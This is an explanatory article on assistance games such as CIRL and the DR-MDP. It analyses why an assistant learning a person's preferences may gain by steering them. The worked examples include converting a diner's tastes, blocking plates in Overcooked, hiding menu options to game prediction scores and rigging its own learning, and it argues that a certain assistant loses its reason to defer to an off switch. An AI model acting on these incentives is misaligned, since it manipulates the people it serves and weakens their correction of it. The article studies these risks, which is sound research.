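# Why an assistant that learns what people want may gain by making their wants predictable or easy to satisfy

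## How assistance games model a person's preferences

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine that work towards the same goal, which only the person knows at the start. Computer scientists use it to study how a machine could serve someone's wants without anyone having to write them down first. The earliest version dates from 2014, and the standard one, from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, dates from 2016.

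Suppose an assistant plans one person's dinners and starts with no information about whether she prefers spicy or plain food. Its score rises only when she enjoys what it serves. It can raise its score by watching what she orders and adjusting the menu, or by serving plain food for six months, until plain food is all she asks for. Either way, her dinners become easy to get right. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) traces in part to the computer scientist Stuart Russell the general worry that a system that straightforwardly maximises the satisfaction of people's future preferences will push those preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Whether that follows depends on how the model defines a preference.

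### The game and its parts

The standard assistance game is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning works out, from someone's behaviour, the reward function behind it, meaning the rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the person values it. The cooperative version makes the person a player too, who can act so as to inform the machine. The game has these parts:

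- States: the situation that both players can see, such as the day of the week and the contents of the fridge.
- Actions: at each step the person and the assistant each do something. She might order a dish, and it might cook one or ask her a question.
- A transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and the two actions.
- The reward parameter θ, which fixes what the person wants. She observes θ at the start and the assistant does not.
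- The shared reward, a single number that both players receive. In short form, R_θ(a) is the value of action a to a person of type θ.
- A starting probability distribution over states and values of θ, which both players know, and a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight.

The assistant shares the person's reward, so it gains nothing from a dinner she dislikes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that infers a reward function from someone's morning routine. If the robot adopted that function as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself, whereas the robot in CIRL is rewarded when the person gets coffee.

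The parameter θ is also static, so nothing the assistant does in CIRL can change what the person wants. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, encode the fixed θ in the transition rule as a factor that equals one if the next θ is the same as the present θ and zero otherwise. The assistant can change only the state of the world and its own belief, which is its probability distribution over the possible values of θ.

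### Learning from one choice

The assistant revises its belief by Bayes' rule. For each possible θ, it multiplies the old probability by the chance that a person with that θ would have made the choice it observed, then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. This requires a model of how people choose, usually Boltzmann rationality, in which a person picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × value). The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. She chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always chooses the best option when β is large.

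Suppose there are two types of diner. The hot type values curry at 1 and pasta at 0, and the plain type the reverse. The assistant starts with a probability of 0.3 that its user is the hot type, and it assumes β = 2. She orders curry. A hot type would do that with probability e²/(e² + 1), about 0.88, and a plain type with probability 0.12. The new probability that she is the hot type is therefore

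0.3 × 0.88 / (0.3 × 0.88 + 0.7 × 0.12) ≈ 0.76,

and the best guess for tomorrow switches from pasta to curry. With an assumed β of 0.5 the same order would raise the probability only to 0.41, and she would get pasta again. The assumption about how well she chooses matters as much as the order itself, and it is often a poor one. Carroll and colleagues point out that an inference of this kind can lead to the conclusion that a weak chess player is trying to lose.

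Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with finer grades of preference. A person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items first, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The robot starts out treating every θ as equally likely. It assumes that people with θ below one third make two staples, people with θ above two thirds make two paperclips, and everyone else makes one of each. If she makes two staples, the robot infers that her θ is below one third, with an average of 1/6. On average, 90 staples are then worth 75 to her, against 50 for the mixed batch, so the robot makes staples.

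A person who understands this arithmetic can use it to get a better result. At θ = 0.49 she slightly prefers staples, and working alone she would make two. In the best joint strategy she makes one of each. Her own output is then worth 0.02 less to her, but she gets the mixed batch, worth 50 to her, instead of 90 staples worth 45.9.

Even a perfectly rational choice can leave the robot uncertain about what a person wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a person and a robot who build one of two shapes out of blocks. One move is the only good next step towards the first shape and one of two equally good next steps towards the second. If the robot's prior probability for the first shape is b, seeing that move raises it to at most 2b/(1 + b), however large β is, so a prior of 0.25 rises to at most 0.4. Whenever the prior is below one third,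 a robot that interprets her moves purely as attempts at the task will build the second shape whatever she does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that models her as choosing moves partly for their value as signals. In the class of games they analyse, this lets the robot identify her goal in one step.

### Planning over beliefs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two-player game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole state. The hidden part is θ. The current state and the current belief about θ contain everything useful from the history of play, so an optimal assistant needs only a rule that maps those two things to an action. To plan, the assistant must work out how each action will change both the world and its belief.

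Malik and colleagues give an example in which a person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and a kitchen robot does not know which. One plan is for the robot to prepare meat first, then add bread if she responds with bread, add tomatoes if she responds with tomatoes, and do nothing if she prepares meat as well. Both recipes use meat, so the first step is useful either way, and her response helps the robot work out which one she wants.

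An assistant's horizon is the number of future steps it takes into account. The diner in the earlier example is the hot type with probability 0.76, so an assistant that cooks curry every night earns an average reward of 0.76 per dinner. If it knew her type, it would earn 1. A questionnaire that revealed her type would therefore add 0.24 per dinner on average. If the questionnaire were so tedious that it cancelled the reward from one good dinner, it would be worthwhile only if the assistant's horizon covered at least five dinners. An assistant with a horizon of one evening would never ask.

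### Why the assistant starts out uncertain

The main argument for this design is that an assistant that is uncertain about its goal has a reason to ask and to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) compare three options for a robot: act at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let the person stop it. Suppose the assistant is about to order a week of groceries that the person will value at +10 with probability 0.7 and at −10 with probability 0.3. Ordering at once is worth 4 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Showing her the list is worth 7, which is 3 more than ordering at once, because she cancels the order in exactly the cases where it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, asking is never worse than the better of the other two options, and that it is strictly better whenever the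 assistant gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

The result depends on two conditions, and either can fail. The first is that the person chooses well. If she makes the wrong call a fraction e of the time, showing her the list is worth 7 − 10e, and the advantage is gone once she errs 30% of the time. The paper's extreme example is a self-driving car carrying a toddler, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. The second condition is that the assistant is uncertain about what she wants. As that uncertainty shrinks towards zero, so does the gain from asking. An assistant that has become sure of someone's tastes has lost its reason to defer to her, whether it became sure by learning those tastes or by narrowing them.

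Advocates also contrast assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the answers that human raters prefer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, object that raters can be fooled, and that scoring single replies discourages a model from asking clarifying questions. In an assistance game, the score depends on the person's actual preferences, θ, which flattering a rater does not change. This advantage holds only as long as the assistant cannot change θ by other means.

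Assistance games have had little uptake in practice. Lawrence Chan, who worked on an extension of CIRL as a student, concludes in *Post-morteming my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that such models were too hard to apply directly to large systems. Laidlaw and colleagues had by then scaled the approach up considerably, with an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where the number of possible goals exceeds 10^400. Real players needed significantly fewer actions with its help. For studying influence, though, assistance games are mainly useful as a tool for analysis, because they specify exactly what the assistant gains and from what.

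### Three things that "changing someone's preferences" can mean

Suppose the diner used to order curry every Friday and now orders pasta. If she has stopped liking curry, this is a preference change. If she never liked curry much and realised it only when she first tried a good pasta, it is a preference discovery. If her tastes and her knowledge of them are the same but curry has become expensive, only her behaviour has changed.

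A preference change is a change in θ. CIRL excludes this by definition, but Carroll and colleagues built a model that allows it, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). Its transition rule takes the assistant's action as one of its inputs and gives the probability of the next θ as well as the next state. In their example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later asks it to forget all that and order fast food. A model with one fixed θ cannot represent the conflict between Alice's earlier and later preferences.

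A person's preferences, θ, can change without the assistant being able to influence them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets preferences differ from round to round but fixes the whole sequence before play begins, so the assistant can adapt to the changes but cannot cause them. The paper also proves that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist well when the sequence can respond to earlier rounds.

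There is good evidence that people's preferences change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews studies in which priorities shift between adolescence and old age, and in which people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. For *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well assistants keep up with changing users, 160 people rated six preferences related to a planned life event, before the event and two weeks after it. For 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. But ratings cannot show whether a person's wants changed or the person learned more about what they already wanted. For example, someone whose ratings change after she moves to the countryside may have discovered what she wanted all along.

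When a person discovers a preference, θ stays the same and her knowledge of it improves. CIRL also leaves this out, since it assumes the person knows θ from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) relaxes that assumption by modeling a person who learns what she likes only by trying things. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) describes users who "construct" preferences, but its formal model is one of discovery, in which the user has a fixed target item and gradually becomes aware of which of its features matter to her. In its study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater, and all of them got stuck on at least one feature. They went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for a technical explanation. But any non-empty answer counted as a success, so an example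 that created a preference would have counted the same as one that revealed an existing preference.

In the third case only behaviour changes. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. People also adapt to the machine. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author on the two 2016 papers, told Daniel Filan in an interview that some users of recommender systems avoid clicking on things that interest them because they don't want to be shown more of the same.

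Researchers disagree about what counts as a preference change. Kanwal and Tran include the effects of hunger. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person's preferences have changed when she doesn't want breakfast because she has just eaten it, and they think it odd to call a corrected belief a preference change. They concede that existing methods for learning rewards from people don't separate these kinds of change. Under the narrower usage, which is more useful for judging influence, θ has changed only if she would now value the same dinner differently in the same condition and with the same knowledge.

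Hadfield-Menell told Filan that θ can represent either a person's overall welfare or how she feels from day to day. If it represents overall welfare, it is reasonable to assume that θ is static, but its link to behaviour may be incredibly complicated. If it represents day-to-day feelings, the link is simpler, but the static assumption is "just wrong". *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that if human values are truly incommensurable, the "true utility function" that these games are meant to estimate does not exist.

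A person's choices alone do not show which of the three events has happened. Chan notes in his retrospective that one can explain any behaviour as a preference, a bias or some mixture of the two, so inferring preferences requires further assumptions. The assumptions in CIRL can lead to badly wrong inferences. In the curry example, each order of curry multiplies the odds that the diner is the hot type by e², and each order of pasta divides them by e². After twenty Fridays of curry and then twenty of pasta, the evidence cancels and the assistant returns to its starting probability of 0.3, even though she has ordered only pasta for the last twenty weeks.

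## What a predictable or easily satisfied person is worth to an assistant

Suppose the dinner assistant thinks its user is equally likely to have either of two tastes, and it must choose one dish for tonight. The numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

| Dish | Worth to a curry lover | Worth to a custard lover | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Custard | 0 | 8 | 4 |
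| Bread | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the assistant has to act on what it believes now, it serves bread and earns 6. If it knew her taste, it would serve curry to a curry lover and custard to a custard lover, and earn 9 on average. If it could choose her taste as well as her dinner, it would make her a curry lover, serve curry and earn 10.

The same three amounts exist in any model with a hidden θ. With b(θ) as the probability that the assistant gives to taste θ, they are:

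- acting under uncertainty: max over a of Σ b(θ) R_θ(a), here 6;
- acting once θ is known: Σ b(θ) max over a of R_θ(a), here 9;
- choosing θ as well: max over θ and a of R_θ(a), here 10.

They always come in this order. An assistant that knows θ can still serve the dish it would have served without knowing, so for each taste its best dish is worth at least as much as that one, and so is the average over tastes. That average can't exceed the value at the best taste.

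The gap between 6 and 9 is the value of perfect information. It measures the predictability incentive, which is what the assistant gains when her taste stops being uncertain. The gap between 9 and 10 measures the ease-of-satisfaction incentive, which is what the assistant gains when her taste is the one that yields the most. Making her a curry lover therefore gains the assistant 4, with 3 from predictability and 1 from ease, while making her a custard lover gains it only 2, because it gains 3 from predictability but loses 1 on ease.

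The office-supplies example from CIRL splits in the same way. Acting blind, the robot makes 50 of each item and earns 50. If it knew θ, it would earn 67.8 on average. If it could choose θ, it would pick 0 or 1, make 90 of a single item and earn 90. If the person makes the two items she prefers, the robot can earn 67.5 on average by watching her. One honest observation therefore provides nearly all the value of predictability, and the robot could gain a further 22 points only if the person changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rule out that change by holding θ fixed.

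### Why certainty pays on average

Let b now be the probability that the diner is a curry lover. The assistant's highest expected reward is max(10b, 8(1 − b), 6), which is 8 when b is 0, falls to 6 at b = 0.25, stays flat until b = 0.6 and then climbs to 10 at b = 1. This curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never runs below it. This follows because each dish's expected reward is a straight line in b, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is always convex.

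Information has value because the curve is convex. An honest and complete answer moves the assistant from b = 0.5 to b = 0 half the time and to b = 1 the other half. The average of the values at those two points, 8 and 10, is 9, which is 3 above the curve at b = 0.5. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves in general that, before costs, acting after an answer is never worse on average than acting at once. The assistant gains nothing from an answer if it would serve the same dish regardless.

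The proof has a condition that matters a great deal here. It covers only questions that change the assistant's information and leave the available actions, and the worth of each action, as they were. Influence breaks that condition. It also breaks the step in which the later beliefs average out to the present one. An assistant that converts every user to curry moves from b = 0.5 to b = 1 every time, whereas under honest questioning it would reach b = 1 only half the time. (Learning that the learner cannot shift on average has a name, unriggable, and the next section takes it up.)

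Convexity also doesn't make every certain belief worth more than every uncertain one. Being 90% sure that she is a curry lover is worth 9, while being certain that she is a custard lover is worth 8. A third diner might be hard to please and value no dish above 4. Being certain about her would be worth 4, less than the 6 that the assistant earns when it cannot tell the first two apart. So an assistant with this reward function doesn't benefit from every way of making people predictable. Turning its user into the hard-to-please diner would make her completely predictable but lower its reward from 6 to 4 points a night.

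### When to ask instead of acting

The idea of valuing information by how much it improves decisions goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956 and the decision theorist Ronald Howard in 1966, according to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026). Its use in assistants built on language models, which often receive vague requests, is recent. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives such an assistant a rule for when to ask a question. For each question it might ask, the assistant works out how its belief would change after every possible answer, finds the value of the best action under each new belief, and averages these values, weighted by how likely each answer is. The value of the question is that average minus the value of acting now. The assistant asks the best question if its value outweighs the burden on the user, and otherwise acts.

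In the dinner example, a question that reveals her taste for certain is worth 3. If her answer points to the right taste only 80% of the time, the assistant's belief moves to 0.8 or 0.2. The best dish is worth 8 in the first case and 6.4 in the second, so the question is worth 1.2. If the answer is right 55% of the time, the belief moves to 0.55 or 0.45. Bread is still the best choice either way, so the question is worth nothing, even though it slightly reduces the assistant's uncertainty. Questions can also be worth more together than apart. One answer that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, but two such answers are worth 0.24 together, because the assistant should switch from bread to curry when both point to curry. An assistant that looks only one question ahead, as under the rule of Dong and colleagues, would not ask the first.

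The usual alternative is to keep asking until confidence passes a threshold, which ignores what is at stake. Dong and colleagues tested both approaches on tasks that included guessing an animal, worth 1 point, and diagnosing an illness, worth 10. Their rule, which needed no tuning, matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

People seem to weigh similar things when deciding whether to ask. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 people played, among other roles, a bartender whose customer wants to know what drinks there are. The bartender could list only the cocktails, list only the soft drinks, list everything, or ask what the customer was in the mood for. Listing everything serves either customer tolerably but makes for a longer answer. When the menu was long, participants asked more often if they did not know which kind of drink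 the customer liked. When it was short, they listed everything instead. In a second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they were to ask before carrying out an instruction. Some uncertainty raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100 compared with none, but further uncertainty added nothing, and more serious mistakes added only about 4 points. So people ask more when the information is more valuable, but how much more they ask matches its value less clearly.

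Other systems ask the question that most reduces their uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a question by its effect on the assistant's uncertainty about the user's true goal. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared this kind of scoring with their own, which counts only the expected improvement in the task. On ambiguous questions, with the largest word budget for each, the uncertainty-reducing version asked about 9 questions and scored 0.536 for correctness, while theirs asked 5.6 and scored 0.553. In a simulated household where the user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, their method satisfied 56–59% of those preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions asked about five times as many and satisfied 44%. The users in both tests were language models.

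The choice between these two scores also matters if the assistant can influence what the diner wants. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that scoring by uncertainty is the special case in which the assistant's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true θ. This reward does not depend on the dishes. If such an assistant could change θ, it would do equally well with a curry lover, a custard lover and the diner who likes nothing, as long as it was certain which one it had. Scoring by task reward at least takes into account whether the diner likes her dinner.

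### Taking the two incentives apart

Three changes to the example show that the predictability and ease-of-satisfaction incentives are separate, and that different remedies work on each.

If the assistant can ask questions without losing points and she answers fully and truthfully, it earns 9 points without influencing anyone. Making her a curry lover still earns 10, so the assistant would gain only the 1 point for ease and no longer the 3 for predictability. In practice, questions recover less than this because people's answers can be incomplete. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), 19 people held facts that a planning assistant needed and answered its questions. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it.

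Suppose the designers rescale each taste so that its best dish scores 1. Bread is then worth 0.6 to the curry lover and 0.75 to the custard lover. If the assistant doesn't know her taste, it serves bread and earns 0.675 on average. It earns 1 if it knows her taste, and no more than that if it chooses her taste. It therefore still gains by making her predictable, but not by making her easier to satisfy. The rescaling must also account for the assistant's effort. If custard takes more effort to make than curry and that effort is deducted separately, the assistant again gains by making her a curry lover, even though she would enjoy either favorite equally.

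Suppose the score depends on the taste she had before the assistant did anything, which Carroll and colleagues call the initial reward. An assistant that converts her and serves curry now earns 10 if she already loved curry and 0 if she did not, an average of 5. Serving bread would earn 6, so converting her now earns 1 less than bread, where before it earned 4 more. It also earns 4 less than asking her first. Of the three changes, only this one removes both incentives by itself, but it has serious faults, which a later section covers.

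### The argument in five premises

The example shows that influence can pay. For it to be the best course for a given assistant, five things must hold:

1. Uncertainty about what the person wants costs the assistant reward.
2. The assistant can affect the person's wants, her knowledge of them, or the options open to her.
3. The assistant's score counts the preferences or the behaviour that result.
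4. Influence costs less than asking, or less than serving the wants she already has.
5. The assistant's planning or training reaches far enough ahead to find that influence pays.

If all five are true, the behaviour with the highest score includes influencing her. A particular assistant may still never find that behaviour, or other training may prevent it.

**Uncertainty reduces reward.** Tang and colleagues measured this by giving four leading language models 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or scheduling staff, in which an operator knew facts that the request and the records left out. Between 5% and 28% of the models' first plans were impossible to carry out when every fact was supplied at the start, compared with 58–98% when the models had to find the facts by asking. The best model's average loss, on a scale where 0 is an optimal plan and 1 an impossible one, rose from 0.03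 to 0.60. The models also chose their questions poorly, uncovering 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that did not.

This evidence supports the premise in general, but little of it concerns wants. Only 9% of the hidden facts changed what the plan should aim for, and the rest concerned things like a driver's finishing time or a vehicle out of use. One task does show the difference between learning a fact and changing it. A sweet factory's glucose syrup has risen in price, which cuts the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe the same. The planner would therefore gain nothing by learning the new price, but would gain $450 if it could bring back the old one.

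An assistant can gain by making a person easier to satisfy even when it already knows exactly what she wants. An assistant that is certain its user is a custard lover earns 8, and would earn 10 if it converted her. Carroll and colleagues describe a case set in *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook together. A robot knows that the person it is helping likes carrying plates. She gets a small bonus for each item of the kind she likes, and she comes to like whatever she does often. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, so it earns 25 points plus a bonus of 1 if she likes plates, or 3 if she likes onions. The robot therefore gains by standing in front of the plates until she gives up and starts carrying onions.

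An assistant can affect the person it helps, but CIRL's assumptions rule out changing her wants or keeping her from discovering them. In the model of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, her wants (θ) change on a schedule set in advance, so the assistant's uncertainty keeps coming back, and it still cannot end that uncertainty by influencing her. CIRL does let the assistant change what is in the fridge, and whether it gains by doing so depends on how it is scored.

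If the assistant's reward is her enjoyment, that reward depends on her tastes after the conversion, so the assistant earns 10 once she values curry at 10. A score based on her behaviour is easier to exploit. Suppose the assistant earns a point each time it correctly predicts her order. With all three dishes on the menu, it is right half the time. If it removes the curry and the custard, she orders bread and it is right every time. It has not changed her tastes, but her average enjoyment has fallen from 9 to 6.

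Suppose that converting her to a curry lover loses a one-off 12 points, because she has to sit through some dinners she doesn't like, and that asking her what she wants loses 2. Over n dinners, serving bread every night earns 6n points, asking first earns 9n − 2, and converting her earns 10n − 12. Converting her beats asking after the tenth dinner, but only because curry lovers are worth more points per dinner. If the best dish were worth 9 to both tastes, converting her would earn 9n − 12, which is always less than asking earns. If predictability is the only gain, influencing her beats asking only when it loses fewer points than the question does.

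Asking can become a heavier burden when a person's wants keep changing or when her attention is scarce. If her taste were drawn afresh every evening, the assistant would have to ask every evening, and conversion would become the better option after the fourth dinner. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study scarce attention by modeling one person who oversees several agents. Each agent can search the records for a missing detail, carry on with other work, or ask her. A question interrupts her, takes time to answer, and may delay an answer that another agent needs more. They prove that no ranking based on each agent's own situation is optimal, since the right order depends on everything in the queue. Coordinating the agents' questions cut total cost by 18–31% on average compared with three standard rules. The agents in the model don't influence what the person wants,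 but the model implies that asking becomes more burdensome as people hand over more work at once. An assistant that already knows what its user will say saves her the same amount of time whether it learned her habits or formed them.

**Planning or training reaches far enough.** With the costs above, conversion is no better than bread for an assistant that looks three dinners ahead, and no better than asking for one that looks ten ahead. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways a short horizon limits influence: influence may take more steps than the horizon contains, or it may fit within the horizon but bring too little benefit to make up for the time it took. Conversion can also arise without deliberate planning. If training rewards a system for how satisfied users are over a whole month, it will favour whatever behaviour produced satisfied users, which may include conversion.

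### Can one compare rewards across different preferences?

The ease-of-satisfaction incentive depends on the claim that curry is worth more to a curry lover than custard is to a custard lover, which many philosophers and economists would reject. The numbers 10 and 8 come from separate scales, each representing the order and relative strength of one person's preferences among the dishes. The scales have no common unit, so we could double every number for the custard lover and still describe her tastes correctly. Custard would then be worth 16 to her, and the assistant would do best by turning everyone into a custard lover. The incentive looks like an artefact of the model because changing the units reverses it.

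Carroll and colleagues take this objection seriously. They note that adding up a person's rewards as her preferences change means assuming that well-being adds up over time and that her earlier and later selves judge on the same scale. Both assumptions are contested, and Carroll and colleagues decline to endorse the second. Asking the two selves to agree on a scale would not help. If each could revise its numbers after seeing the other's, the custard lover would raise 8 to 12 to avoid conversion, the curry lover would respond with 15, and the revisions would never end.

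The objection weakens the case for the predictability incentive much less. Under the doubled numbers, the assistant earns 9 if it acts without knowing her taste, 13 if it knows her taste and 16 if it chooses her taste. The value of knowing is therefore 4, up from 3. Its size depends on the units, but it is above zero on any scale because no single dish is best for both tastes. Showing this only requires comparing dishes within each taste.

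As for ease of satisfaction, the argument is only that the assistant's score is higher when the person loves curry. The objection would be a good one against the claim that the person is better off, but the score has units whether or not anyone can justify them. A recommender system that maximises clicks counts a user's clicks the same way before and after her tastes change, so training will favour the tastes that produce more clicks. Putting θ into the state, so that there is formally a single reward function, doesn't avoid the comparison, because someone still makes it when they decide what number each taste gives to each dish.

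Rescaling every taste to a maximum of 1 also compares people's welfare. It implies that a curry lover eating curry, a custard lover eating custard, and a diner who has never much enjoyed anything eating a favorite dish are all equally well off. This may be acceptable as a way to remove an incentive, but it is hard to defend as a view about welfare, since it would mean that nobody could benefit from acquiring a taste for something she enjoys more.

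Carroll and colleagues add that the numbers are not enough to tell which changes are welcome. In one of their examples, a feed can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, a change he would hate beforehand and endorse afterwards. In another, a fitness app can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and wants to be left alone, and she is glad of it afterwards. The two cases have the same states, actions, transitions and rewards, so any rule based only on these must either permit both interventions or forbid both.

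## When an assistant can affect the preference it is learning

In standard CIRL, an assistant cannot change what a person wants. Later versions relax that restriction in different ways, and a separate theory about agents that learn their own goals includes a test for whether an agent can influence what it learns.

### Why a fixed θ removes the incentive

A CIRL game draws θ once, at the start, together with the first state of the world. Since θ represents what the person wants and no action can change it, the assistant cannot gain by making those wants easier to satisfy.

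The predictability incentive survives, and in CIRL the assistant can pursue it only by learning. This follows from a property of Bayes' rule: averaged over everything the assistant might observe next, its later belief equals its present one. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale. If b(θ) is the present belief and b(θ | o, a) is the belief after taking action a and observing o, then for every action a

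Σ P(o | a) b(θ | o, a) = b(θ), summing over the observations o.

The assistant believes the diner is the hot type with probability 0.3. With β = 2, it expects her to order curry with probability 0.35, which would raise its belief to 0.76, and pasta with probability 0.65, which would lower it to 0.055. The weighted average of these two later beliefs is 0.3, and no action by the assistant changes that average. But the assistant can choose actions that spread its later beliefs further apart, such as asking a clear question, and it gains from the spread because its reward is convex in its belief.

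The identity holds only if the assistant uses the same model to predict what she will do and to interpret what she did. Suppose it hides the pasta. An assistant with a consistent model knows that she would now order curry whatever her taste, so it learns nothing from her order and its belief stays at 0.3. But suppose the assistant interprets every order as a free choice, while using a more accurate model to predict that she will order curry if it hides the pasta. It can then raise its own belief to 0.76 by doing so. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) identifies this weakness in CIRL. Because nobody observes θ, no data can correct the rule that links her behaviour to it, so the designer has to supply the rule. The usual Boltzmann-rational rule does not cover behaviour that the agent has distorted.

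The same paper proves that, under three conditions, an agent of this type can gain nothing from influencing a person's behaviour except better information about θ. Her behaviour must not change the world, give information about anything except θ, or directly affect the reward. CIRL allows violations of the first and last conditions, since she can do part of the task herself. If she chops the vegetables, the assistant gains by getting her to chop them well, regardless of what that reveals about her tastes. Even when all three conditions hold, the agent may seek information by unpleasant means, as in the paper's example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

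### What each version of the game holds fixed

In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, the assistant also cannot change θ, which is the blueprint of a house drawn from a dataset at the start of each episode. A move earns a point if it brings the building one block closer to the blueprint. A plain box would be easier to help with than a decorated house, but the assistant has no way to replace one with the other. It also trains with a fixed model of the player, whose moves depend only on the blueprint and the current state of the building. The simulated player can respond to a half-finished wall, but she cannot get used to the help or lower her standards. With this assistant, the share of the house that got built rose from 71% to 80% and the player's own building moves fell from 200 to 158, and none of that improvement can have come from changing what she wanted.

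*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) describes another version, in which the person sees only part of the situation. The table compares it with standard CIRL, the Minecraft and online games, the assistive bandit and the DR-MDP.

| Version | What the model holds fixed | Incentive that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CIRL (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | θ, which the person knows | Learning θ, and influencing her actions where they do part of the work |
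| Minecraft game (Laidlaw and colleagues) | θ within each episode, and the player's rule for choosing moves | Learning θ, and changing the building she responds to |
| Online game (Ananthakrishnan and colleagues) | The whole sequence of θ, before play begins | Learning what her signals mean |
| Assistive bandit (Chan and colleagues) | θ, which the person has yet to discover | Learning θ, and affecting what she finds out |
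| Partially observed game (*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*) | θ, which the person knows | Learning θ, and affecting what she sees |
| DR-MDP (Carroll and colleagues) | Only the rule by which θ changes | Changing θ, for predictability or for ease |

The online game shows how well an assistant can do when a person's wants vary but do not depend on the assistant's behaviour. In each round the person sees her current θ and acts. The assistant sees her action, responds, and sees a reward between 0 and 1, but it never sees θ or what another response would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by regret, which compares the reward the two players earned with the reward of the best fixed pair of strategies chosen in hindsight.

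They give efficient learning rules for both players that earn nearly 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that best pair's reward. The total shortfall from this level grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. For 10,000 rounds, the shortfall is on the order of 1,000 points, or 0.1 per round, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, and the shortfall per round shrinks as play continues. If the players agree beforehand on a code she can use to announce a new strategy for the assistant, the total shortfall grows only as √T, which is the best possible rate.

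The 63% comes from the difficulty of choosing a small menu. Suppose she has two signals and a hundred possible tastes. The assistant in effect assigns one dish to each signal, and she sends the signal that gets her the better dish for today's taste. Choosing a few dishes that together please as many tastes as possible is a well-known hard problem. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use it to prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63%, unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem that most computer scientists think are different, are the same.

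The guarantee no longer holds if each new preference can depend on earlier rounds. In the paper's simplest counterexample, there are three tastes and two signals, and the players score only when the assistant serves the dish that matches the taste. In hindsight, some fixed pair of strategies always scores in at least two thirds of the rounds, by giving up on the rarest taste. But because the players choose their strategies independently of each other, an opponent who studies the history before setting each taste can always find one that they will get right at most half the time. The players therefore average at least a sixth of a point per round less than the best fixed pair, however long they play.

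That opponent is as hostile as possible, but nobody sets people's tastes in order to thwart their assistants. The result shows where the proof stops working, but it doesn't estimate how well an assistant would do with someone whose tastes respond to it. Regret would be a poor measure here anyway, because it compares the assistant's strategy with another one on the same tastes, when the other strategy would have produced different tastes.

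### Learning processes that the learner can steer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes learning more generally, without a θ that exists before the learning starts. The agent takes a fixed number of actions and makes an observation after each, and the complete record of actions and observations is a history. A learning process is any rule that gives, for each complete history, the probabilities of the candidate reward functions. The agent tries to maximise the reward of its history according to whichever function it ends up with. The rule doesn't have to be sensible, so one under which the agent adopts the last goal it wrote down would also count.

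Two properties separate better rules from worse ones:

- A process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines the reward function, and the history serves only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. Formally, there must be a distribution η that gives the probability of each reward function R in each environment μ, such that P(R | history) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | history), summing over environments.
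- A process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the expected reward function at the end is the same whatever the agent does. To average reward functions, one averages the numbers they assign to each history. Any other process is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because beliefs about the environment obey the same averaging identity as beliefs about θ.

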